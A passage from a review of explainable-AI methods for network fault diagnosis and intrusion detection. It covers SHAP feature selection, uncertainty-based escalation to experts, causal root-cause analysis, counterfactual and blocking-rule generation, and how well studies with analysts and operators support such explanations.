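| Hardware failure | Equipment breaks | 1,222 | 0.98 | Site visit |

The detector used 35 features. Five described the link's design, and the other 30 were measurements of power and errors, ten from each slot. XGBoost classified 93.6% of the test windows correctly, a random forest 93.0% and a neural network 88.7%. The score for interference is uncertain because a test set of a fifth of the data contains only about ten interference windows. In the split that the conference paper describes in detail, XGBoost classified eight of ten correctly.

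Ayoub and colleagues then used SHAP to choose features. They trained the detector, ranked its features by SHAP value, removed the lowest and trained again, repeating this until none were left. The most accurate detector used 11 of the 35 features, while the same procedure with XGBoost's built-in importance measure kept 17. With the 11 features, accuracy rose from 93.6% to about 94.1%. Ayoub and colleagues call this a 1% improvement, but it is half a percentage point, or two or three windows in a test set of about 500. Part of that gain may be luck, since they chose the best result from a long series of models. The more useful finding is that removing most of the features did not reduce accuracy.

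Features that a model doesn't need can still matter for diagnosis. If the laser's temperature and the error rate always rise together, this procedure may discard the temperature as redundant, and no later explanation of the detector could include it. An operator who removes a feature from the detector should therefore keep recording it.

SHAP also ranked the features for each cause. Low minimum received power at both ends of the link counted most towards a diagnosis of deep fading, which makes physical sense. But the overall ranking depended on the model. XGBoost and the neural network shared six of their top ten features. The minimum power that the link tolerates in its current signal format ranked second for the neural network but was not in XGBoost's top ten. Both models had learned from the same failures with the same causes, so at least some of the difference must come from the models.

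### What the misclassified windows showed

In the conference paper's test split, XGBoost misclassified 32 of 503 windows. In 22 of these, it confused deep fading, extra attenuation and low margin with one another. Going by the repairs in the table, eight mistakes would have sent a crew to a site unnecessarily, and 11 would have led to a remote fix when the link needed a visit. The type of mistake matters as well as the number, because some sites are so remote that a crew might need a helicopter.

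Ayoub and colleagues used LIME to explain a low-margin window that the model had labelled as deep fading, once for each of its two candidate causes. Both explanations contained the same features, and each feature counted either for both causes or against both. For example, the number of seconds with severe errors in the last slot supported both causes. Some of the features that mattered in this window were not typical of these causes, which suggests that the training data contained few windows like it.

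This explains why the model gave substantial probability to two causes, but less well why it ranked the wrong one first. The probabilities of the six causes add up to 1, so a feature that counts against hardware failure can raise the probabilities of deep fading and low margin together. Explaining the difference between the scores for deep fading and low margin would help show why the model chose one over the other. The conference paper presents only this one window, which is weak evidence of a systematic confusion.

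The later paper uses SHAP to compare two hardware failures, one classified correctly and one misclassified as low margin. In the first, most features pushed towards the right answer, while in the second, several pushed against it. Ayoub and colleagues suggest that an expert should check the model's reasoning in such explanations. If it looks sound, the label may be wrong and the expert can correct it. If it looks wrong, the model has learned a false relationship or the case is unusually hard. Ayoub and colleagues do not say how many labels the experts corrected, so the benefit of this step is unknown.

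### Using uncertainty to choose what to explain

An expert who had to read an explanation of every prediction would save little time over diagnosing the failures by hand. To pick out the doubtful ones, Ayoub and colleagues train ten XGBoost models with different random seeds and compute

knowledge uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average H(each model's prediction)

where H is entropy. Suppose there are two models and two possible causes. If both models give each cause 50%, the average prediction is as uncertain as the individual ones, and the result is zero. The models agree that the readings are ambiguous. If one model is certain of the first cause and the other is certain of the second, the average is again 50% each, but the individual entropies are zero. The result is then one bit, the maximum for two causes. Disagreement of this kind suggests that the training data did not settle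 the question.

The detector sends a prediction to an expert when this number exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more mistakes but creates more work:

| Windows sent to an expert | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| None | 6.56% |
| 1.8% | 5.05% |
| 6.3% | 3.06% |
| 16.1% | 1.01% |
| 46.7% | 0% |

At the 6.3% setting, the model had misclassified more than half of the windows that reached the expert, so this was an efficient use of the expert's time. Reducing the error from 1% to zero requires the expert to check another 31% of all windows, because the model assigned high confidence to some of its mistakes.

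These figures are based on the assumption that the expert always finds the right cause. They would be the same if the expert never saw an explanation, so they show the value of the uncertainty filter but not of SHAP. Testing SHAP would mean comparing experts' accuracy on the doubtful windows with and without SHAP explanations.

The filter also responded to unfamiliar failures. Ayoub and colleagues left one cause at a time out of the training data, then compared windows with that cause to windows with known causes. The window with the omitted cause had higher knowledge uncertainty about 89% of the time. This matters because an ageing network can develop new kinds of failure that the detector has no label for.

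Knowledge uncertainty was also slightly better at finding mistakes than total uncertainty, scoring 0.87 against 0.85 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Ayoub and colleagues conclude that the mistakes come from causes with too few training examples, but that can be only part of the explanation. Low margin and self-interference had almost the same number of windows (190 and 187), yet their F1 scores were 0.76 and 0.98. Low margin may be difficult mainly because its readings resemble those of other causes.

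### One optical monitor or three

Karandin, Ayoub and colleagues (2022), in *If Not Here, There*, studied fault localisation on a testbed in Sendai, Japan. A light signal passed through nodes A, B, C and D over three links. The researchers added 11 decibels of loss to one link and used an XGBoost model to identify the faulty link. Monitors at B, C and D measured the signal-to-noise ratio every second. The model received the average, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and peak-to-peak range over 100 seconds, either from D alone or from all three monitors.

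Accuracy was close to 1 in both cases, but the explanations differed. With three monitors, SHAP mostly showed clear patterns. For a fault on link 3, between C and D, three of the four main features came from D, just after the fault. The fourth was a high average at C, which indicated the signal was healthy before link 3.

For a fault on link 2, between B and C, the two main features came from the monitors at B and D. B is upstream of the fault, and its readings mattered because they ruled out link 1. The model's label gave the correct location, but anyone who assumed the fault was at the highest-ranked monitor could have sent a technician to the wrong place.

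With only the monitor at D, all five features had similar importance. No single feature was clearly related to a fault on link 1, so the model must have relied on combinations of features. Karandin and colleagues acknowledge that even in this small network it was hard to tell whether the model had learned general patterns or overfitted the training data. They recommend adding at least some monitors, partly because these make explanations easier to check.

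A clear pattern can still be hard to justify. With three monitors, the model recognised a fault on link 1 by a low peak-to-peak range and a high standard deviation at B. Both measure how much a signal varies, and they usually rise and fall together. Karandin and colleagues say an expert could easily verify this pattern, but they do not give a physical reason for it. They also tested only one type of fault at one size, so the model may depend on details that would change with a different fault.

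### Predicting 5G link failures from earlier trouble

*An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* presents Prometheus, a system that uses SHAP to simplify neural networks that predict whether a 5G radio link will fail the next day. The models' inputs are four days of link measurements, along with weather data and fixed properties of each site. The data came from the operator Turkcell and covered 1,388 rural and 1,674 urban sites. Failures made up 0.3% of the rural records and 0.06% of the urban ones.

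Prometheus computed SHAP values for the failures that a network had predicted correctly and kept the features that accounted for 95% of the total importance. It then removed the parts of the network that had processed the discarded features. Two kinds of network went through this procedure, a transformer and an older design called an LSTM, which reads the days in order:

| Detector | Parameters | Rural F1 | Urban F1 |
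|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original | 13,400 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Transformer, simplified | 5,800 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| LSTM, original | 154,700 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| LSTM, simplified | 11,000 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The simplified transformer, which uses no weather data, had higher precision and recall than the original. Explanations can therefore lead to a smaller and better detector. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because Prometheus chose the features using failures in the test data.

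The paper's conclusion that Prometheus identifies the "key causes" of radio link failures is much weaker. In the original transformer, the two most important features for rural failures were the number of seconds a link had been unavailable and its background error count, which together received almost 86% of the importance. A link that was unavailable for part of the previous day already had a problem, so these features show that a fault was developing but not what started it.

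To support its conclusion, the paper reports that the simplified transformer's F1 score dropped to zero when the most important feature was removed from its input. This is good evidence that the model depends on the feature. It has no bearing on whether unavailable seconds cause failures, because the test changed only the model's input and nothing about the links.

The results also do not show that weather is unimportant. Rain could weaken a signal and cause both the unavailable seconds on one day and the failure on the next. If a model already has the unavailable seconds as an input, adding rain data would improve it little. The original LSTM did give weight to temperature, precipitation and humidity. The paper attributes this to the LSTM's weakness with complex data, which is plausible given its low scores, but the disagreement between models also suggests that the rankings describe the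 models rather than the causes of failure. Explaining only correctly predicted failures also leaves out any sudden storm damage that the model missed because the link had shown no earlier symptoms.

### Shapley values on a causal graph

Finding a cause requires information about how faults spread. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of AI for network operations, recommends that a diagnosis include a path from the symptoms to the candidate causes.

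Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. They write each variable as

Xⱼ = fⱼ(parents of Xⱼ, Nⱼ)

The parents are the variables with arrows pointing to Xⱼ, and the noise Nⱼ stands for everything else that affects Xⱼ. The method uses Shapley values to divide the abnormality of one reading among the noise terms, so a variable gets credit only for the part of its behaviour that its parents don't explain.

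One of their numerical examples fits the overheating laser. Let T be how far the temperature is above its average, in standard deviations, and let the error rate be E = T + N, where N has the same spread as T. Suppose T is 2 and N is 1, so E is 3. Because E varies more than T, this is 2.1 standard deviations above E's average. Choosing the most abnormal reading would therefore wrongly identify the error rate as the cause, even though the temperature caused most of the rise. Given the temperature, the error rate was only one standard deviation higher than expected, and a deviation at least that high happens about 16% of the time.

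The Shapley calculation uses the probability of an error rate at least as far from average as the observed one:

| What is known | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.034 |
| T = 2 | 0.159 |
| N = 1 | 0.023 |
| Both | 1 |

Each contribution is the change in the logarithm of this probability, averaged over the two orders in which T and N can become known. The temperature contributes 2.66 and the noise 0.72, so the temperature accounts for 79% of the total. For a detector that uses only the error rate, the temperature's contribution would have been zero.

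The answer depends on the graph. If the arrow ran from the error rate to the temperature instead, the method would trace the fault to the error rate, even with the same readings. Janzing and colleagues assume that the graph is known, that it still holds during the fault and that the noise terms are independent of one another. If the broken fan is missing from the graph, the method can trace the fault back only to the temperature.

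Connections between components can also fail. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms*, note that the earlier Shapley method assumes the connections themselves have no faults. They let the strength of each connection vary, and they divide the blame among connections as well as components. They also replace Shapley values with Integrated Gradients, so the computing time grows in proportion to the size of the graph, which the user still has to supply.

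Even with a correct graph, a small fault can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024) injected faults of different sizes into simulated data and found that its method might have difficulty when the fault was smaller than the normal noise or when the faulty variable had no effect on the target.

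A less demanding approach keeps SHAP but averages only over feature orderings in which causes come before their effects. In *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) show that this can give counter-intuitive attributions, which they consider arguably incorrect for finding root causes. Adding causal order to a model's explanation therefore doesn't ensure that it identifies the cause of a fault.

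A causal graph may be only one part of a practical diagnosis system. *NetRCA* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes an entry in a challenge that supplied a causal graph and 2,984 samples from a wireless network, about 45% of them labelled. Entries gained a point for each correct cause and lost one for each wrong cause, and the highest possible average was 1. XGBoost alone scored 0.781. Adding engineered features raised this to 0.866, and adding a search over the causal graph raised it to 0.879. The full system, which also used more training data, readable rules and an attribution model, scored 0.918. The graph search added little by itself, although the team had also used the graph to design some of the features.

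### NetCause: removing a fault and replaying the incident

A cloud network can have millions of devices, too many for anyone to draw a complete causal graph. *NETCAUSE* (Chraim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the network's known layout and learns how faults spread through it. In one real incident, two routers lost packets because two controllers, two steps away in the network, had become unreachable. The part of the network under investigation contained 113 nodes and 868 connections.

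NetCause, which a team at Amazon Web Services developed, has a neural network that predicts the state of every node from its past states and those of its neighbours. The state consists of 27 yes/no signals, 15 for faults such as a failed link and 12 for actions such as maintenance. The model learned from 1,500 incidents over six months and did not need to know their causes. To diagnose a new incident, NetCause removes one earlier fault or action from the record, runs the model again and measures how much its predictions change:

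influence = Σ w(t) × |log p(observed state) − log p(observed state, candidate removed)|

The sum runs over all nodes and the time from the candidate to the customer impact, and the weight w(t) is larger near the impact. NetCause repeats this for every candidate and ranks the candidates by influence.

Chraim and colleagues tested the ranking on 31 incidents in which engineers had identified the causes. They compared it with three simpler methods, including a score that combines time, distance and severity in the way operators do:

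| Method | True cause ranked first | True cause in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| NetCause | 11 | 17 |
| Operators' rules | 6 | 15 |
| Nearest to the impact | 2 | 17 |
| Closest in time | 0 | 8 |

NetCause's first answer was correct in 35.5% of incidents, 16.1 percentage points more than the operators' rules achieved. Incidents had an average of 5.4 correct causes among 67 candidates, and naming any one of them counted as a success. A random choice would have been right in about three incidents, so choosing the nearest or the most recent event was no better than guessing. However, an engineer willing to check five candidates would have done as well with the five nearest events as with NetCause's top five.

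With 31 incidents, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 21% and 53%. Chraim and colleagues acknowledge that the test is small and expect more training data to help. On current evidence, NetCause is useful for deciding what to check first but is wrong too often to trigger repairs automatically.

The formula also adds up changes across all nodes, so a fault that disturbed many devices could rank above the cause of the customer's problem if that cause affected only the routers where customers lost packets. The time weighting reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

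The methods differ mainly in what a user has to know or assume:

| Method | Information needed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP on a detector | The detector and a baseline | None about how faults spread, so it cannot name a cause |
| Shapley values on a causal graph | The graph and normal data | The graph holds during the fault, and the noise terms are independent |
| Nguyen and colleagues' extension | The graph and normal data | As above, but connections may also be faulty |
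| NetCause | The network's layout and past incidents | No hidden factor affects both earlier and later states, and the learned model is accurate |

A power problem could break NetCause's assumption if no signal records the power supply. If the problem disables a controller and then, a few minutes later, a router, the model may learn that controller failures cause router failures. Removing the controller's fault from the record would then appear to prevent a router outage that would have happened anyway.

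### Agreement with experts

Researchers often check whether an explanation matches expert diagnosis. *SHAP-assisted EE-LightGBM model for explainable fault diagnosis in practical optical networks* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.9711 on equipment from a backbone network. It infers causes from the features most correlated with faults and finds them consistent with diagnostic expertise. This check can catch absurd explanations, such as one that attributes hardware failures to a link's identification number.

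Agreement between a model's explanations and experts' reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks when the experts also supplied the labels. In the microwave study, experts labelled every window, and the features were the ones they normally use for diagnosis, so a model trained to imitate them should rely on similar readings. A match shows that the model learned their method, including any mistakes in it. The conference paper explicitly assumes that the experts' labels are correct.

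Experts can also agree with an explanation that identifies a symptom. Engineers know that unavailable seconds and high error counts accompany link failures, so the Prometheus rankings look right to them. The paper cites earlier telecommunications research to support the rankings, but the same research would also support a detector that recognised only symptoms.

Disagreement is just as hard to interpret because, as Ayoub and colleagues point out, the model may have used the wrong features or found a relationship the experts didn't know about. The labels for NetCause have a different limitation, since engineers chose the earliest signal they could find in the chain of events, and that signal may itself be a symptom of something no monitor recorded.

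Cilínio (2024) wants explanations to speed up fault diagnosis in mobile networks by letting engineers validate a suggested cause instead of searching for one. That could save time, but engineers who see the suggestion first may stop looking if the cause seems reasonable. It is safer for engineers to record their own diagnosis before they see the model's.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the experts' judgement is better still. On a testbed, researchers can create a fault, as Karandin and colleagues did, so they know the cause for certain. In a working network, an operator can record which repair ended the failure. For the overheating laser, that means replacing the fan and checking whether the temperature and then the error rate return to normal. Repairs can mislead too. Restarting a device may clear the symptoms for only a day, and a technician who replaces three parts at once won't know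 which one was faulty. The record should list every change and whether the fault came back.

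## Giving explanations to analysts and network operators

Someone who receives an alert has to decide whether to dismiss it, investigate it, block some traffic or send an engineer. A security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks, divides these decisions among different people. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), Tier 1 analysts sort incoming alerts, Tier 2 analysts investigate and escalate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for threats and do forensic work. An explanation that takes a long time to read may help a Tier 3 analyst but slow down a Tier 1 analyst with a long queue.

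### One alert and four decisions

Suppose a detector labels a connection to a company's server "SSH brute force", and SHAP produces this list:

| Feature | Value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Forward packets | 24 | +0.31 |
| Spread of gaps between forward packets | 0.02 s | +0.22 |
| Destination port | 22 | +0.14 |
| Mean packet length | 110 bytes | +0.08 |

The source could be an attacker guessing passwords, or a backup program that keeps retrying an expired one. Both could produce almost the same flow, and therefore almost the same list. Each decision depends on other information:

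| Decision | What the person needs to find out |
|---|---|
| Dismiss | Does the source belong to the company, and does it often connect to this server? |
| Investigate | Did any login succeed, on which account, and what did the source contact next? |
| Block | Do legitimate users or programs share the source address? |
| Send an engineer | Is faulty equipment losing packets and forcing the sender to repeat them? |

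The answers are in login records, equipment inventories and fault logs. The detector never received these records, so even a perfectly faithful attribution would not contain the answers.

The features listed in a real explanation can be hard to interpret. For one alert in the Tallinn data, *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* shows a LIME explanation in which a SignatureIDSimilarity of at most 0.01 and the external port counted towards classifying the alert as "important", while HttpStatusSimilarity counted against it. An analyst would need to know how the software computes these similarity scores, and the explanation still wouldn't show which machine to check.

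### Translating features into analysts' terms

After finding four published anomaly detectors hard to explain, Kumar and Thing (2026) developed EXP-SEC, which they present in *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. It has three modules:

1. A forensic module isolates the packets or flow that probably caused the alert. This matters for detectors that score each packet partly on earlier traffic, since the packet that triggers the alert may not be the suspicious one.
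2. An explanation module scores groups of related features. The groups can overlap, and some can count more than others. Forward packet length, for example, could belong to one group for packet size and another for traffic from the sender.
3. A mapping module translates the scores into terms that security analysts use.

Kumar and Thing compared EXP-SEC with *xNIDS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023). EXP-SEC did better on measures designed for groups and overlaps, and about equally well on descriptive accuracy, sparsity and stability. These measures assess only the explanations, so the comparison doesn't show whether EXP-SEC would help an analyst make better decisions.

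Translation can also introduce mistakes. If "many forward packets with regular gaps to port 22" is translated as "password guessing", the explanation is easier to read, but it rules out the backup program without new evidence. A safer translation would be "repeated short exchanges with the SSH service, which can indicate password guessing or an automated login that keeps failing".

*PROVEX* (2025) gives an example of an explanation an analyst can use immediately. The detector it explains tracks which programs start other programs and open files on a computer, so the raw data is already closer to what analysts know. One line of the proposed display shows that the web server nginx started the command shell bash, an event never seen before on that system. The analyst can then examine those two programs and look for that event in the logs. Flow data cannot provide this much detail, however well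 someone translates it.

### Choosing what context to show

ContextBuddy, a 2025 research system, helps analysts by selecting context for an alert in a series of decisions about what to show next. It uses imitation learning, which trains a model on analysts' recorded choices so that it copies their strategies. For the SSH alert, such a system might learn to show whether the source had connected before, and then whether any login had succeeded.

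The designers first tested ContextBuddy with simulated analysts, programs that learn to classify alerts by trial and error. ContextBuddy raised their F1 score by 2.5% on the HIKARI-2021 dataset and by 9% on UNSW-NB15, and false positives stayed below 1%. Unlike human analysts, however, these programs do not get tired or trust a confident display too much. Part of the 9% gain might also disappear on a real network if the selected context included shortcuts such as time-to-live.

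Context is more useful than attribution when the detector is wrong. An attribution only shows what drove the detector's output, while a record showing that the source is the company's backup server gives the analyst independent grounds to overrule the detector. Because ContextBuddy imitates analysts, it also learns their bad habits. If they rarely check whether a login succeeded, it may rarely suggest that check.

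### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have altered the detector's output. For the SSH alert, it might be "with 9 forward packets instead of 24, the detector would have labelled this flow normal". Unlike an attribution, it includes a value that an analyst could compare with ordinary traffic.

Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, generate counterfactuals with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data. Their method adds noise to an attack flow and then removes it in steps. At each step, it adjusts the flow to reduce

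loss = error relative to the verdict "normal" + distance from the original flow

so the result moves towards a normal verdict without straying too far from the attack. Training a second model to take larger steps cut the number of steps from 2,500 to 250. This faster version found at least one counterfactual that changed the verdict for 99% or more of 1,000 attack flows on each of three datasets. The changes were not small, though:

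| Dataset | Features | Average number changed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 34 | 17.9 | 53% |
| CIC-DDoS-2019 | 32 | 16.3 | 51% |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 49 | 30.7 | 63% |

An analyst learns little about which features matter from an explanation that changes 31 of them. An older method, DiCE, changed an average of only 3.6 features on CIC-IDS-2017 and reversed the detector's classification of every attack, but it took about 36 seconds, compared with half a second for the newer method. On CIC-DDoS-2019, DiCE reversed the classification of only 4% of attacks.

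Galwaduge and Samarabandu consider their counterfactuals plausible because a statistical test for outliers gave them low scores. Yet the examples they print for one attack flow break basic arithmetic. This is the third of five:

| Feature | Original flow | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Forward packets | 2 | 1 |
| Longest forward packet | 581 bytes | 0 bytes |
| Total length of forward packets | 1,162 bytes | 77,926 bytes |
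| Duration | 3 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| Packets per second | 666,668 | 0.04 |

One zero-length packet cannot total 77,926 bytes, and one packet in a microsecond is a rate of a million packets per second. All five counterfactuals give a packet rate that is inconsistent with their packet count and duration. Checking each one against protocol and arithmetic rules would have caught these errors.

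It is also difficult to call counterfactuals "actionable" in network defence. The idea became popular for decisions such as loans, where an applicant can use the explanation to qualify next time. In a network, the sender controls most of the features, so the attacker is best placed to change them as the counterfactual suggests. A defender has to turn the counterfactual into something else, such as a filter.

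### Rules drawn from counterfactuals

Galwaduge and Samarabandu make filters by withholding one type of attack from training, generating counterfactuals for it, and training a decision tree to separate the attack flows from their counterfactuals. The paths through this tree become rules. They claim in the abstract that the rules can effectively filter incoming attacks, but say in the discussion that testing this was outside the scope of the work. They also trained the tree on artificial normal flows, so separating those flows from attacks would not show how much real traffic a rule would block.

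Some of the rules are risky to use without interpretation. One rule for a flood that abuses LDAP directory servers requires at least one ACK flag and a protocol number from 4 to 11. That range includes TCP but not UDP, which such floods normally use, so the rule probably describes normal traffic rather than the attack. An operator who used it to block traffic could cut off ordinary TCP connections and let the flood through.

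### From attributions to blocking rules

xNIDS generates blocking rules from attributions instead. It first has to deal with detectors that use traffic history. During a scan that tries several protocols, for example, the latest packet shows only one of them. Wei and colleagues found that between 26% and 36% of anomalies, depending on the dataset, could not be explained properly from the current input alone.

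xNIDS therefore searches for a short stretch of history that gives nearly the same anomaly score as the full history. If the score differs by 0.01 or more, it doubles the number of past inputs, and otherwise it halves the number to look for a shorter stretch. It makes at most ten such changes. It then tries leaving out each host and each protocol in turn, and drops those that don't affect the score. What remains is the traffic that the explanation has to cover.

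Next, xNIDS makes altered copies of this history, with recent inputs more likely to be selected, and fits a linear model to the detector's scores, much as LIME does. Wei and colleagues handle dependent features by putting each feature into one group, such as the TCP fields, and minimising

(1/2n) Σ (y − g)² + (1 − α)λ Σ √p(q) ‖β(q)‖ + αλ Σ |β(i)|

Here y is the detector's score for each of n altered copies, g is the linear model's prediction, β(q) contains the coefficients of group q, and p(q) is the number of features in that group. The first term favors a close match between g and y. The second can set all of a group's coefficients to zero, so an explanation of a UDP flood can leave out all the TCP fields. The third removes single features from the remaining groups. The settings α = 0.05 and λ = 0.2 put most of the penalty on groups.

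The program then sets how much traffic a rule should cover by counting the packets that share an address, a port or a protocol. If the largest count is for a port or protocol, several hosts are probably involved. If the largest count is for an address, the rule covers one host when the important features include several ports or protocols, and one flow otherwise.

In an example from Wei and colleagues, 12 packets came from one address and 9 shared a protocol and port, and the important features were TCP, the SYN flag and the address. xNIDS chose a rule for a single flow, but the operator had selected the "aggressive" strategy, which always blocks the host, so the final rule dropped everything from that address for 600 seconds. Operators can instead select a "passive" strategy, which blocks only flows, or an "assertive" one, which keeps the scope that xNIDS chose. xNIDS can write the rule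 for any of four common tools, including the Linux firewall iptables.

The choice of strategy made a large difference:

| Strategy | Malicious traffic blocked | Normal traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 74.3% | 0.3% |
| Assertive | 95.7% | 1.5% |
| Aggressive | 97.3% | Much more, since infected hosts also send normal traffic |

These figures are averages over five attacks, before Wei and colleagues corrected the detector's errors. After the corrections, the passive and assertive strategies blocked less than 0.04% of normal traffic. Some corrections improved the detector, but one narrowed the rules instead. The detector had flagged 137,583 harmless items of traffic from infected hosts, and the original rules blocked 136,425 of them. Rules limited to malicious flows blocked none, although the detector still flagged them all. Rules with a suitable scope can therefore limit the damage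 from a wrong alert even when the detector hasn't been fixed.

This is the strongest evidence for any of the four approaches because it measures what happens to traffic. But it comes from recorded traffic, so nobody lost access to a service and no attacker reacted. An attacker who knew about automatic blocking could forge an innocent machine's address to get it blocked. xNIDS lets operators exempt critical services, and a short time limit on each rule reduces the harm from mistakes.

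Wei and colleagues also present case studies of how explanations help operators. In one, xNIDS identified three protocols as the important features of a scan, and under the heading "Network operators' understanding" they write that this matches the known attack. The paper mentions no operators who took part, so this is the researchers' own interpretation, which shows that the explanation is plausible.

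### Turning attributions into prose

A large language model can turn a list of attributions into sentences. *Bridging the Trust Gap in AI-Driven Optical Networks with Structured Explainability* (Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for this called Capture–Characterize–Communicate. First, the system saves the model's inputs, its output and the state of the network at the time of a decision. Second, SHAP or another method measures which features drove the decision and how they interacted. Third, the system produces a short card with the reason for the decision, the main factors and something for the operator to verify. The card links to the saved data so that someone can check it after an incident.

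Rezaei and colleagues applied the framework to a model that predicts whether a new lightpath will have an acceptable bit error rate. They put the highest-ranked features and interactions into a fixed prompt, from which the language model wrote the explanation. This is a planning task, but a fault alert could go through the same steps. In their other example, on routing, they used SHAP to explain a surrogate trained to copy the routing model, so text based on those attributions would describe the surrogate.

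The fixed prompt limits what the language model is likely to invent but does not prevent invention. For the SSH alert, a language model might write:

*An attacker is trying common passwords on the administrator account to gain a foothold in the network. The rapid, regular attempts are typical of an automated tool.*

The attributions support only the regular timing, and the port suggests SSH. The flow features do not record passwords, accounts or intentions. The language model could have taken those details from the label "SSH brute force" and the many descriptions of such attacks in its training data. The details may be true, which makes it harder to notice that the model added them.

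A reviewer can check such text in four steps:

1. Split it into separate claims, and match each one to a feature, value and direction in the attribution or to a named record such as a login log. Delete any claim without a match, or mark it as a guess.
2. Compare every number and ranking with the saved data. A program can do this automatically.
3. Give the language model a false attribution for the same alert, for example one with the top feature replaced, and ask for a new explanation. If the story stays the same, it did not come from the attribution.
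4. Test the attribution itself for faithfulness. An accurate description of a wrong attribution is still wrong.

*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) uses language models for a related check, on reports that analyse alerts. One of its examples criticises a report for calling an alert a false positive because the traffic was "confirmed to be used for business purposes". The detection system had found specially crafted characters in the traffic, and the report did not explain why legitimate business traffic would contain them. The paper acknowledges that few practitioners took part in its human evaluation. A language model that checks another's text may accept the same familiar story, so a person should still compare some explanations with the saved data.

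### What studies with people have found

ContextBuddy's designers tested it with 13 people who were not security experts. Each person classified alerts with and without the system, and accuracy was 21.1% higher with it (p = 0.008). Few studies provide such direct evidence of better decisions. But non-experts have the most to gain from being shown what analysts usually look at. Experienced analysts might gain less, or lose time on context they already know.

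Rezaei and colleagues report that people rated 97.5% of the lightpath explanations as accurate, and that including interactions between features raised perceived usefulness by 12%. They do not report how many people rated them. A reader can judge an explanation accurate because it agrees with the attributions or because it sounds right, and only the first is a check on the language model. Rezaei and colleagues say that non-specialist staff can act on a two-sentence explanation, but the ratings do not show whether those actions would be correct.

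Other evaluations are smaller still. *PROVEX* concludes that its explanations help, based on its developers' own analysis and feedback from peers. *Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (2022) reports an interview with one expert with more than ten years of experience, who used prior knowledge to interpret explanations of suspicious log entries. Such an interview can reveal confusing displays but not how often explanations lead to correct decisions.

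*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues, 2026) cites a much larger effect, saying that rule-based explanations raised analysts' alert-validation rates from 61% to 94%. It attributes this result to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) to Enhance Trust Management in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Mahbooba, Timilsina and colleagues, 2021). The abstract of the 2021 paper describes extracting decision-tree rules from the KDD data and comparing the tree's accuracy with that of other algorithms, but it mentions neither analysts nor a validation task. The figure is therefore unconfirmed, and it can't serve as evidence that explanations help analysts until the experiment behind it is found.

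### Trust, correct decisions and over-reliance

Even if the figure were confirmed, a higher validation rate could be bad news. Suppose analysts review 100 alerts, of which 80 are real attacks and 20 are false alarms:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks confirmed | 64 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| False alarms dismissed | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 84% |
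| Alerts confirmed as attacks | 70% | 92% |

Explanations improve overall accuracy here, and analysts would probably say they trust the detector more. But the analysts also accept 14 false alarms instead of 6. Following a detector even when it is wrong is called over-reliance. If each confirmed alert triggers an automatic block, the explanations more than double the number of wrongful blocks.

The results from the network studies above do not separate cases where the detector was right from cases where it was wrong, so they cannot show whether over-reliance occurred. The closest evidence comes from Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, in which explanations usually left the typical participant neutral about a flawed image classifier. Participants judged the model as a whole, however, and an analyst under time pressure may respond differently to a single alert. Tolay rightly warns that attributions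 alone do not establish analyst trust, and trust is the wrong goal when an alert is wrong.

### What a good trial would measure

A good trial would give practising analysts alerts whose true causes the researchers know, for example from staged attacks and deliberately created faults. It would include false alarms, and also missed attacks that the detector labelled normal. The researchers would randomly assign each analyst's alerts to different displays:

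- the alert alone
- the alert with context
- the alert with context and an attribution
- the alert with context and a written explanation
- the alert with context and a fake explanation of similar length, built from randomly chosen features

The fake explanation matters because people may respond more to being given a reason than to its content. If it improves ratings as much as the real explanation does, the ratings are weak evidence of the real explanation's quality.

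In a trial, analysts would record a decision on each alert before and after seeing the explanation. The main results should be the share of false alarms they dismiss and the share of real attacks they pursue, reported separately, along with the time taken. If analysts can block traffic, the trial should also count the legitimate connections they interrupt. For network operators, it should record whether the first repair ended the fault and how many site visits were unnecessary. The trial can also include a questionnaire about trust, but not as a substitute for these measures.

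How well a trial can detect over-reliance depends largely on how many false alarms it includes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50% in the share of false alarms correctly dismissed, a trial would need roughly 90 judgements of false alarms for each display. With 13 participants, that is about seven per person, though the trial would need more in practice because one person's judgements tend to be similar. The trial should also last several weeks, since analysts who check every explanation on the first day may stop once the detector has been right fifty times in a row.

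## Choosing between explaining a detector afterwards and using readable rules

When a detector is made of readable rules, the rules that determine whether to raise an alert also explain it, so the detector doesn't need a surrogate. This avoids the main weakness of post-hoc explanations, which can describe something other than the detector. But researchers disagree about whether such a detector can catch enough attacks, and a set of rules can grow too large for anyone to read.

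### The case for readable models

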